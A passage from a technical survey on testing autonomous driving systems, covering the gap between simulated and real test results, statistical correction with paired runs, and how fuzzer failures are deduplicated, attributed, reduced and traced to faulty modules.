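A discrepancy between simulation and reality affects a test result only if it changes the vehicle's behaviour enough to alter the verdict. In the earlier pedestrian crossing with an ego speed of 10 m/s and a trigger distance of 16 m, the simulated vehicle stops 2.7 m short. A real pedestrian in dark clothing reflects less light, so the ADS might recognise the pedestrian only from 14 m. The vehicle then brakes later and stops 0.7 m short, which is still a pass. If the ADS recognises the pedestrian only at 12 m, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s, even though it passed the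 test in simulation.

Localization error can change a test's verdict even if the ADS detects everything around it. Suppose an ADS plans to stop at a red light with its bumper 0.5 m before the line. With the exact position from the simulator, it stops there. On a real road, it may estimate that it is 0.8 m further back than it is and stop 0.3 m past the line, so the red-light oracle reports a violation that the simulation missed. With an error of 0.4 m in the same direction, it would stop 0.1 m before the line and pass. A simulator that adds too much position noise would produce false alarms.

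### Apollo on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated runs with runs of a real Lincoln MKZ driven by Apollo 3.5. They built a detailed model of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the LGSVL simulator. They then wrote a Scenic program for one situation, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

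A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, but its side is only 0.95 m away, so the rule is much stricter at the side. In one run on the track, the distance fell to 1.58 m without a collision, while in another the car hit the pedestrian dummy at a recorded distance of 2.06 m.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases for the track and ran them 23 times in total:

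| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The verdicts matched in 5 of the 8 runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) and in 14 of the 15 runs of safe cases (93.3%). The collision happened in one of the five unsafe runs, when the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused.

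This is good evidence that simulation can help choose track tests, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. The evidence that cases that pass in simulation are safe on the track is much weaker. If 1 in 15 of the roughly 1,268 passing cases failed on the track, there would be about 85 real failures among them, compared with 16 among the 26 or so cases that failed in simulation. The true number is probably lower, since the one mismatch came from a case chosen for being close to failure. But even a 1.3% failure rate among the passing cases would produce more than 16 failures, and five runs of clearly safe cases are too few to rule that out.

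Results also varied between track runs of the same case. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. This was partly because the equipment could not start the pedestrian dummy automatically, so a person started it when a countdown ended. To separate such errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues took the dummy's actual timing and movement from four track runs and simulated each run five more times.

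Fremont and colleagues measured the difference between paths with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two runs in metres or seconds. If one run is a second behind an otherwise identical run throughout, the distance between them is 1. Real and simulated runs were 5 to 11 apart, and repeated simulations of the same run were 1 to 4 apart. On a measure that averages over the whole run, the distances were about 1 between real and simulated runs and about 0.3 between repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because LGSVL did not model the effect of a slight uphill slope. They concluded that the simulation was good enough to find similar behaviour but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

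### A small car and its simulated twin

Physical failures are inexpensive to study with model cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical Donkey Car with a simulated version on copies of the same 11 m track, without traffic. For each of three types of lane-keeping network (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), they trained one network on 30 laps in the simulator and another on 30 laps with the physical car. Their results therefore combine the effect of the simulator with that of using differently trained networks.

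In normal driving, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and the physical car, but the distribution of the car's positions in the lane did. The same angles can produce a different path if the car applies them in different places, for example by starting every turn 10 cm late. The physical car corrected its course more often and more sharply, and its networks' predictions were more uncertain. Stocco and colleagues suspect that noisier camera images and the delay between a command and the motors' response caused these differences. The difference in position was large for the Chauffeur network but negligible for Epoch, so it may depend as much on the network as on the simulator.

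To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images during driving in 19 ways, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths. In 285 pairs of runs, the car left the track for good in 152 simulated runs and 191 physical ones. Including brief departures, the totals were 197 and 206, so the physical car failed only slightly more often, but its failures were more often severe.

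Stocco and colleagues report that 58% of the pairs of simulated and physical runs matched, but they compared a severity score that depends partly on where on the track the car failed, so two failures in different places do not match. Their other figures imply that about 85% of the pairs agreed on pass or fail alone. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 settings that passed in simulation, a false-confidence rate of 29%, and passed in about 18 of the roughly 200 that failed in simulation. The car drove each setting only once in each environment, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs.

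Attacks on the images had the opposite result. For each network, the researchers computed a fixed pattern that pushes the steering to one side when added to every camera image. The attacks caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated runs but only 22 of 36 physical ones, and no attack did more damage in reality than in simulation. Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated runs and none of its physical ones.

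The attack probably works better in simulation because simulated images are clean and repetitive. The attack pattern consists of small pixel changes tuned to the images the network learned from. In the simulator, nearly the same pixel values return on every lap, so the changes keep their effect. Real images vary from moment to moment with light and camera noise, which disrupts the pattern. Stocco and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by adding noise to the simulated images. They also added the pattern digitally in both environments, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could produce the same effect with a poster beside the road.

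The simulator was still useful for deciding which passing tests to repeat on the physical car. When Stocco and colleagues selected only those with above-median network uncertainty, they needed 42 physical tests instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures. A random choice of 42 would catch about 12. The 4 missed failures are 16% of the 25, but the researchers give the share as 5% because they divide by all 86 tests.

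### The same software in four set-ups

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of differently trained networks by running the same software everywhere, again on a Donkey Car. One system was a DAVE-2 network that had learned from real camera images. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor. Both had to keep to a lane and steer around obstacles in four set-ups:

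- In software-in-the-loop tests, the car and its sensors were simulated.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved, but the ADS received simulated sensor data. A tracking system measured the car's position 100 times a second so that the simulator could render the view from there.
- In mixed-reality tests, the real car used its real sensors, and a program inserted virtual obstacles into their data.
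- In real-world tests, everything was physical.

On an easy course, both systems passed every run. The harder tests had these numbers of failures:

| System and course | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, obstacles in and after a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
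| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator thus produced false alarms for DAVE-2 on one course and missed real failures in another room. On the first course, DAVE-2 probably failed in simulation because the simulated images were unlike the real ones it was trained on. In the unfamiliar room, Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging scenery lacked the visual differences that caused the network's errors in reality. Because the simulator erred in both directions, a tester cannot correct its results by assuming it is always too strict or always too lenient.

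For the modular system, the researchers could test the cause directly by giving the planner the exact obstacle positions instead of the system's own perception output. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then passed. The real failures had come from perception errors that the simulated depth sensor did not reproduce.

Mixed reality matched the real result in every row, but only the obstacles were virtual, so there was less to simulate incorrectly. The samples are also small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%, so the true rates behind the two matching results of 4 out of 8 could differ considerably. And a full-size car in rain at 20 m/s may behave differently from an indoor model car at walking pace.

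### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications for their 2026 mapping of the research. Of the 235, 179 (76%) try to reduce the reality gap and 56 (24%) only measure it. Full-size vehicles appear in 76 studies. Perception is the most common focus, and 84 studies address only perception. No study focuses mainly on localization, although seven include it among their research targets. The stop-line example suggests that this omission matters, at least for tests of traffic rules.

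The mapping sorts most measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies cover at least two families, nine cover at least three, and three cover all four. Sensor comparisons are the most common, appearing in 107 studies. Only 34 studies measure safety outcomes, which are closest to the verdicts a fuzzer produces. A study can therefore report that its simulated images have become more realistic without checking whether the ADS now passes and fails the same tests as in reality. Of the 103 studies that only try to reduce the gap, 15 have no substantive evaluation.

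Even the 61 studies may not all trace a sensor error through to a changed verdict, and the mapping did not record how many do. It also covers only peer-reviewed publications in English since 2018, so it leaves out much of what companies measure with their own test fleets.

### Making the simulation more realistic

The most direct remedy is to measure the real sensors and vehicle and adjust the simulator until it matches them. In the mapping, 28 studies model the physics of sensors, and half of these studies model laser scanners. They reproduce effects such as a laser beam weakening in bad weather or a scan losing some of its points. For vehicle dynamics, engineers send the same commands to the real and the simulated vehicle and compare the movements.

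A calibrated simulator can still be wrong about behavior that the engineers did not measure. In the 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the real model car's average turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 m in both directions. They suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns. An ADS that corrects its path can compensate by steering harder until the wheels reach their steering limit. On a sharp left bend, the simulated car might therefore stay in its lane where the real one could not.

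Image translation changes the simulator's images but not its physics. A neural network learns from simulated and real images to make a simulated scene look like a photograph. Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN, a network that does not need matching pairs of images, to train a program that estimated the physical car's position in its lane from camera images. Its average error was 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide. In testing, translation may alter something important, such as a distant pedestrian a few pixels high. Images that look alike to people can also produce different responses inside the ADS, so a tester has to compare the driving as well as the images.

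Neural rendering learns a three-dimensional representation of a scene from the camera and laser data of a recorded drive, then generates what the sensors would register from a slightly different position. This can reproduce real streets in detail, but it is most reliable near the recorded path. A fuzzer is designed to make the ADS swerve or brake unexpectedly, which takes the vehicle to positions where the recording provides less information. The other road users in the recording were also reacting to the original car, so the simulation needs a new model of their behaviour once the ego vehicle does something else.

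Learned world simulators replace most of the simulator with a neural network, which generates the next sensor data from the previous data and the vehicle's commands. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Waymo's world model, which can generate data for several sensors. They argue that testers need to check such models from new viewpoints and find out whether road users react plausibly, objects stay consistent over time, and data from different sensors match. The data for these checks must be separate from the data used to train either the simulator or the ADS. If the network generates only sensor data, there is no exact record of where a pedestrian was, so a collision oracle has to estimate the position.

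The most common remedy in the mapping is to use real equipment, as 56 studies do. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car can brake for a virtual pedestrian on an empty track. The tyres, brakes and delays are real, but no pedestrian is at risk. If the ADS receives simulated sensor data, however, the perception gap remains, which is probably why DAVE-2 failed its vehicle-in-the-loop runs. Mixed reality keeps most of the real sensor data, though the virtual objects may still look or reflect differently from real ones. Both methods need a vehicle and space, and tests run in real time, so they are better for checking a fuzzer's findings than for running thousands of scenarios.

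The test should depend on the suspected fault. If Apollo's planner chooses a dangerous path even with exact obstacle positions, a vehicle-in-the-loop test can show whether the real car would follow that path into a collision. If Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian in simulation, only a test with real sensor data and a realistic target can show whether it would also do so on the road.

### Correcting an estimate with paired runs

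A simulator can also be useful without being accurate, as long as its errors are predictable. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a small number of paired runs, in which the same situation has a real and a simulated result, to correct an estimate from many simulated runs. Let $F_i$ be the real result of pair $i$, $G_i$ its simulated result, and $G'_j$ the result of an additional run that exists only in simulation. With $n$ pairs and $k$ additional runs, the estimate of the average real result is

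$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

The factor $\beta$ measures how strongly real results change with simulated ones. Suppose the smallest distance to another vehicle averages 3.0 m in the real runs and 3.4 m in their simulated counterparts, while the additional simulated runs average 3.0 m. The paired runs were therefore easier than usual by 0.4 m. With $\beta = 0.9$, the method lowers the real average by 0.36 m, to 2.64 m. The simulator's overestimate of the distance does not affect this correction, because the same error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

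The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated results. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

Luo and colleagues applied the method to real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs them with neural rendering, using 138 paired episodes at intersections and 781 additional simulated ones. Real and simulated values for the distance to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real episodes would have without simulation. In another test, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the basic method saved almost no real trials.

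The correlation in the driving data is probably unusually high because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the real drive. If the simulated car follows nearly the same path as the real one, its distance to the nearest vehicle will be nearly the same. A collision verdict in an invented scenario is much harder to predict. In Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs, the correlation between simulated and real verdicts was about 0.61. If those runs were a random sample, adding unlimited simulation would make them only as informative as about 36 real runs.

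The runs were not a random sample, and neither are the scenarios a fuzzer selects. Sim2Val assumes that the pairs and the additional simulated runs both come from the situations the tester wants to average over. It also estimates an average, not rare extremes, and a car could keep a safe average distance but still collide once in a thousand episodes. The method therefore suits a company that wants to know how well its system drives overall, but it cannot establish whether a particular failure found by a fuzzer would occur on a real vehicle. That requires reproducing the failure itself, preferably several times.

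### What UNECE and Euro NCAP ask for

Assessors face the same problem when a company submits simulation results as evidence of safety. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, has published guidelines on assessing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about scenarios outside that comparison. For example, a company that has compared pedestrian crossings only at speeds up to 10 m/s would need a reason to rely on its simulator at 20 m/s.

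Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a virtual-testing protocol that combines qualification of the simulation model with physical verification. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the protocol permits idealised perception. Tests run this way can support a limited assessment of how a car responds to a known obstacle, but like the Apollo tests that bypassed perception, they cannot reveal a failure to detect one. They would have missed all four real failures of the modular system in the 2025 experiments.

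Lambertenghi and colleagues call for research to turn the aims of the UNECE guidelines into measurable limits for specific claims. A single limit for all tests would not work, because a position error of 0.8 m may be harmless on an empty motorway but determine whether the vehicle passes a test at a stop line.

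## How raw failures are sorted, attributed and reduced

Fuzzers produce failures faster than engineers can study them. In 12 hours on one straight road, AV-Fuzzer recorded an average of 246 violations with Apollo 8.0. Lu and colleagues attributed only 37 of these to Apollo, and those 37 fell into about five patterns. Before looking for a fault in the code or repeating a crash on a test track, engineers therefore need to group duplicates, work out which failures the ADS caused, and remove from each scenario anything that did not contribute to the failure.

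### When two failures count as one

Nejati and colleagues used the strictest rule, under which two failures are different if any input value differs. Two crashes count as separate failures even if the only difference is that the pedestrian walks at 1.50 m/s in one and 1.51 m/s in the other.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a coarser comparison to measure how varied a set of scenarios is. They divide the surroundings of the ego vehicle into eight positions and speeds into steps of 10 mph. A scenario becomes a set $F$ of entries such as "vehicle 1, step 2, directly ahead, 30–39 mph", and the distance between two scenarios is

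$$1 - \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

A scenario with two vehicles and two steps per vehicle has four entries. If two such scenarios share three entries, they have five distinct entries in total, and the distance between them is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. Speeds of 30 and 39 mph count as equal, but 29 and 30 mph count as different.

Other methods compare the paths of road users. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds up the distances between matching waypoints of two paths, then averages over all pairs of road users from the two scenarios. A scenario needs a value of at least 10 to count as new. But the formula pairs each road user with every road user in the other scenario, so an exact copy can count as new. If two vehicles stay 4 m apart over ten waypoints, comparing the scenario with itself gives $(0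 + 40 + 40 + 0)/4 = 20$. Comparing each vehicle only with its counterpart would avoid this.

Clustering programs group failures by features of the run. *scenoRITA* (2021) describes a duplicate detector that records eight features at the moment of each collision and groups the collisions with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points close together. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) turns each run into a sequence of events, such as cut-ins and braking, and groups runs with similar sequences. This reduced about 200 different failures per driving system to about 12 groups, though in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator.

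Five invented collisions show how much the choice of definition matters:

| Collision | Place on the route | Time | What happened | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 12 s | ego vehicle hit a car that cut in | 4 m/s |
| 2 | 110 m | 13 s | ego vehicle hit a car that cut in | 5 m/s |
| 3 | 400 m | 45 s | ego vehicle hit a car that cut in | 6 m/s |
| 4 | 405 m | 46 s | ego vehicle turned left into an oncoming car | 7 m/s |
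| 5 | 800 m | 90 s | ego vehicle hit a car that cut in | 8 m/s |

Yang and colleagues' rule for SimADFuzz treats violations as different if they are more than 10 seconds or 30 metres apart. It sorts the five collisions into three failures: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 alone. Sorting by what happened gives two failures, because only collision 4 differs from the rest. The SimADFuzz rule merges two collisions that probably have different causes and separates three that probably share a cause. DBSCAN, applied to impact speed alone, would link all five collisions into one group with a radius of 1 m/s but would link none of them with a radius of 0.9 m/s.

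Sorting failures by what happened usually takes manual work. Cheng and colleagues classified BehAVExplor's violations by hand into 16 kinds, of which 8 were collisions and 4 were cases of driving over illegal lines. Lu and colleagues put two violations in the same pattern only if they share the type of violation, the number and manoeuvres of the other vehicles involved, and the faulty part of the ADS or other cause. This grouping is close to what an engineer needs, but it requires a diagnosis first and can split one fault into several patterns. For example, four of their 20 patterns involve Apollo wrongly labelling a slow vehicle as one it could ignore, and they count separately because the vehicles were making different turns.

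### Failures that other road users cause

A run may fail for reasons unrelated to the ADS. Yang and colleagues point out that a vehicle that stops for too long may be stuck in a traffic jam. Lu and colleagues give three typical collisions that other drivers cause: a car hits the stationary ego vehicle from behind, swerves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it while abruptly changing speed, or runs a red light at high speed and hits it in the junction.

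Such collisions are common because a scripted car follows its planned path even if the ego vehicle has stopped in the way. DynNPC, the fuzzer by Lu and colleagues, instead chooses the other vehicles' movements during the run. Every 0.1 seconds, it looks for vehicles that have finished their last manoeuvre and plans the next one:

1. It predicts the ego vehicle's path from its speed and direction or, at a junction, from its destination.
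2. It lists the manoeuvres that the other vehicle may make. The vehicle must be at least 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle to brake or change lanes in front of it. It also has to signal, obey traffic lights and stay clear of solid lines.
3. It picks a manoeuvre that crosses the ego vehicle's predicted path, or a random one if none does.
4. It sets the speed so that the vehicle reaches the shared stretch of road after the ego vehicle (yielding), at the same time (adversarial) or before it (overtaking).

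A genetic algorithm chooses the weather, the signals, the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and the strategy each vehicle uses in step 4.

Lu and colleagues compared DynNPC with AV-Fuzzer, AutoFuzz, BehAVExplor and CRISCO, which builds scenarios from behaviour patterns in recorded traffic. They ran each fuzzer five times for 12 hours on Apollo 8.0 in LGSVL, with at most four vehicles per scenario. A diagnosis tool based on a language model first judged whether Apollo had caused each violation. Two researchers then independently inspected and classified the violations attributed to Apollo, and a third helped settle disagreements. AV-Fuzzer ran only on the straight road because its published version does not support crossroads. The averages per run were:

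| Road and fuzzer | Violations | Caused by Apollo | Share | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 | 15% | 4.8 |
| Straight road, AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 | 17% | 3.0 |
| Straight road, CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 | 49% | 6.6 |
| Straight road, BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 | 74% | 10.2 |
| Straight road, DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 | 81% | 11.8 |
| Crossroad, AutoFuzz | 112.4 | 15.2 | 14% | 2.6 |
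| Crossroad, CRISCO | 104.0 | 33.4 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Crossroad, BehAVExplor | 84.8 | 47.4 | 56% | 4.4 |
| Crossroad, DynNPC | 85.0 | 69.8 | 82% | 7.2 |

On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer recorded the most violations but came fourth once Lu and colleagues counted only those that Apollo had caused. DynNPC led on both roads, but its lead in patterns over BehAVExplor on the straight road is less certain than it looks from the five-run averages of 11.8 and 10.2. Each run finds a whole number of patterns, so at least one BehAVExplor run must have found 11 or more, and at least one DynNPC run 11 or fewer. Lu and colleagues don't describe a second inspection of the violations that the tool attributed to other drivers, so the table may miss some of Apollo's failures.

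The share depends strongly on the minimum distance in step 2. Averaged over both roads, the results were:

| Minimum distance | Violations | Caused by Apollo | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 404.8 | 141.9 | 7.0 |
| 30 m | 137.6 | 111.6 | 9.5 |
| 40 m | 82.8 | 78.6 | 5.5 |

(The paper lists 116.6 for Apollo's violations at 30 m, but its results for the two roads average 111.6.) The 20 m limit exposed more of Apollo's failures, but a tester would have to find them among 263 others. The 40 m limit left almost nothing to discard but also made the traffic less demanding. DynNPC's standard setting cannot test how Apollo handles cut-ins from less than 30 m away, which human drivers often make in city traffic.

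The results also depend on the other vehicles' strategy. When all the other vehicles were adversarial, DynNPC found 291 violations caused by Apollo on the straight road, nearly twice as many as with mixed strategies, but they fell into only 10 patterns. When all the other vehicles tried to overtake, Apollo caused only 24% of the violations. In most of the rest, a fast vehicle hit the stationary ego vehicle.

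A fixed distance also ignores speed. Humeniuk and colleagues calculate the gap that a driver must leave when moving in front of the ego vehicle or braking there:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f\,\tau + 5$$

Here $v_f$ is the speed of the following (ego) vehicle, $v_l$ that of the leading vehicle, $a = 5$ m/s² the deceleration of both when braking, and $\tau = 0.2$ s the reaction time. If both drive at 10 m/s, the safe gap is 7 m. If the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the leading vehicle at 5 m/s, the safe gap is $60 + 5 + 5 = 70$ m. DynNPC's 30 m limit is much too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second.

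The testing program Dynasto discards a collision if the other car cut in or braked too close to the ego vehicle, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. It uses the remaining collisions to train an adversarial driver by reinforcement learning, then varies the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm. It found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained driver alone. However, the rules apply to the whole run up to the collision. If the ego vehicle copes when the other car cuts in too closely, but hits that car 20 seconds later through its own fault, Dynasto still discards the collision. A time limit on the rules would keep such failures.

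### Collisions that the ADS could have avoided

Who is responsible for a collision and whether the ADS could have avoided it are separate questions. If a car runs a red light 40 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the other driver is at fault. But the ego vehicle from the earlier examples can stop in 13.3 m, so an ADS that doesn't brake has also failed. An ADS that drives too fast in fog may be unable to avoid a collision in the last two seconds before impact, but it is still to blame. Recording both answers for each failure makes it possible to find such cases, which would be hidden if each failure had a single label.

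Ghazal and colleagues test avoidability by examining the last two seconds before impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in that time, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

At 10 m/s, the required distance is 9.2 m. A vehicle approaching a stationary lorry at that speed is 20 m away two seconds before impact, so the collision counts as avoidable. At 30 m/s, the vehicle is 60 m away but needs 70.7 m. Without free space to the side, the collision counts as unavoidable, even if the lorry was visible from 300 m. The formula also leaves out reaction time, which makes some sudden encounters look easier to avoid than they were.

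The share of collisions that are avoidable can depend more on how the ego vehicle drives than on which scenarios the fuzzer finds. With CARLA's built-in driver, 40% of the collisions were avoidable under one speed policy and 80% under another. Ghazal and colleagues chose the limits themselves and treat avoidability as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

A more direct test is to look for a safe path that the vehicle could have taken. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses such paths to characterise scenarios. The results suggest that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of the generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact. But an ideal system may rely on information that no real sensor could have detected, such as where a hidden pedestrian is about to appear.

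In 2020, Alessandro Calò, Paolo Arcaini and colleagues counted a collision as avoidable if the same path planner would have prevented it with different settings. For example, the planner may avoid the crash if it gives more weight to distance from obstacles and less to smooth driving. One of their methods first searches for a collision and then for settings that avoid it, while the other searches for both together. The settings they find are evidence that the software can handle the situation. However, these settings could cause crashes in other situations, and a failed search does not prove that a collision was unavoidable.

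### Removing road users one at a time

A fuzzer may add ten vehicles to a scenario in which only two contribute to the crash. After a failure, Tian and colleagues remove the vehicles that did not contribute. Their program, LEADE, tests Apollo 7.0 in situations that human drivers handled safely. It uses a multimodal language model to turn videos recorded from moving cars into scenarios, then varies them while keeping each road user's general behaviour. In each experiment, they made 1,000 scenarios from 100 videos and excluded violations caused by other road users' illegal actions. The paper gives the average number of scenarios with violations that remained as 143 in one place and 167 in another.

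LEADE then removes one road user, replays the scenario and checks whether the violation still occurs. If it does, that road user is not essential. Tian and colleagues sorted the violations by their essential road users and found ten types, seven of which required two other road users. In one of these, Apollo waited to turn left until an oncoming car had passed, then misjudged the distance and speed of a second car following the first and turned into it.

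This check can go wrong when two road users have the same effect. Suppose two parked vans each hide the same pedestrian from the ego vehicle. If a tester removes only one van at a time, the crash still happens in both tests. Neither van appears essential, although the crash requires at least one of them.

### Delta debugging with four road users

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed for ordinary programs, avoids this mistake by making each successful removal permanent. It tries removing large parts of the input first, then smaller ones. Suppose a failing scenario contains a cyclist (A), a parked van (B), an oncoming car (C) and a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van (D). The ego vehicle hits the pedestrian only if the van hides them, so the failure requires B and D.

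| Run | Road users present | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | pass | try the other half |
| 2 | C, D | pass | divide into four parts |
| 3–6 | A, B, C and D, each alone | pass | leave out one part at a time |
| 7 | B, C, D | fail | remove A permanently |
| 8 | B, D | fail | remove C permanently |

The algorithm stops here because neither B nor D alone caused the failure in runs 4 and 6. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing scenario may still exist if reaching it requires removing two elements at once.

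Halving is not worthwhile with four road users, because removing them one at a time and keeping each successful removal would take only five runs. Halving saves runs when the input is long. If only one of 64 elements is essential, delta debugging finds it in at most 12 runs, while removing elements individually takes about 64.

Both methods need a definition of what counts as the same failure. If the ego vehicle hits the cyclist after the van is removed, the verdict is still "fail", and an algorithm that checks only the verdict will go on to reduce a different crash. The tester therefore has to compare each new failure with the original, using one of the definitions used to identify duplicates.

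### Reducing a failure that occurs only sometimes

If a scenario fails in only 30% of runs, a single run will reject a harmless removal 70% of the time. Pablo Valle, Shaukat Ali and Aitor Arrieta address this problem in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Their basic method runs the original input 30 times, groups the failures into clusters and selects the largest cluster as the target. It then runs each shortened input 30 times and accepts it if it meets two conditions:

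- The odds of the target failure in the original runs, divided by the odds in the new runs, are at most 1.68.
- For each measured characteristic of the failure, such as where a robot left its track, a Mann-Whitney test finds no significant difference between the original and new failures ($p > 0.05$).

Suppose the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, so its odds of failure are $15/15 = 1$. A shortened input that fails 12 times has odds of $12/18 = 0.67$, which gives an acceptable ratio of 1.5. With 11 failures, the ratio is 1.73 and the method rejects the input. A shortened input with a true failure rate of 50% would fail 11 or fewer times in about 10% of 30-run tests, so the method sometimes rejects a good reduction.

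The second condition is weak when failures are rare. If the original and shortened inputs each fail three times, the exact Mann-Whitney test cannot produce a $p$-value below 0.1. The test therefore cannot reject the shortened input, however different the failures are, and only the clustering can still distinguish the two sets of failures.

Valle and colleagues also developed a faster method. It runs a shortened input once and provisionally continues if the result resembles the target failure. It runs the input 30 times only if the first result does not resemble the failure, or before accepting the final input. If the final input fails this full check, the method returns to an earlier version. A third method adds starting points at which the system is in a stable state, such as when all the elevators in a building are stationary.

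The researchers tested these methods on software that assigns elevators to passengers, a small rover that follows a track, and a robot arm, but not on a road vehicle. The methods shortened the run by starting it later and did not remove individual objects. Starting a driving scenario later would raise the problem already seen with Foresee's clips, that an ADS may behave differently without its memory of the earlier journey.

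Valle and colleagues reported the time saved but not the number of runs saved. The faster method took significantly less time than the basic one in 6 of 14 tests: two of six with elevators, one of three with the rover and three of five with the robot arm. The third method, with 30 repeats, took an average of 3.3 to 6.8 hours to reduce a rover failure, depending on the track, and removed 60% to 84% of the time before the failure. With ten repeats it took about two hours, but on one track the reduced input reproduced the failure only 56% of the time, compared with 100% with 30 repeats.

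The reduced inputs reproduced their failures more consistently than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that shorter runs leave less opportunity for random variation. The acceptance rule probably also contributes, because it rejects inputs that fail much less often but accepts any increase in the failure rate. A reduced input is therefore useful for debugging, but its failure rate should not replace the original scenario's.

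The savings would also depend on how many attempts preserve the failure. If six successive shortenings all do, the basic method needs 180 runs to check them and the faster one as few as 36. In the example with four road users, six of the eight attempts make the failure disappear, and each of these would trigger the full 30 runs. Including the 30 runs of the original scenario, the total would fall only from 270 to about 248, or just over four hours at a minute per run.

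When reduction takes that much simulation, a team would probably group its failures first and reduce one from each group. LEADE reduces failures before grouping them, so that irrelevant vehicles do not make similar failures look different. This is practical when failures recur reliably and each removal needs only one replay.

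## How the cause of a failure is found and turned into a regression test

A reduced scenario shows which road users a crash requires, but not which part of the software went wrong. If the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, perception may have missed the pedestrian, prediction may have forecast that they would stay at the kerb, planning may have braked too late, or control may have applied too little brake. The collision can look the same in all four cases. *DriveFuzz* reports a manual analysis that replayed each recorded run and checked each stage in turn, starting with whether the sensors had read the surroundings correctly.

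### How an error travels through the modules

Each module works from the output of the one before it, so a module can do its job correctly and still produce a dangerous result. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The software detected her about five seconds before the impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle. With 1.5 seconds left, when she had entered the vehicle's lane, it classified her as an unknown stationary object and planned a path around her current position, which would have suited an object that stayed there. According to the official accident report, each change of classification erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software did not predict that she would keep walking.

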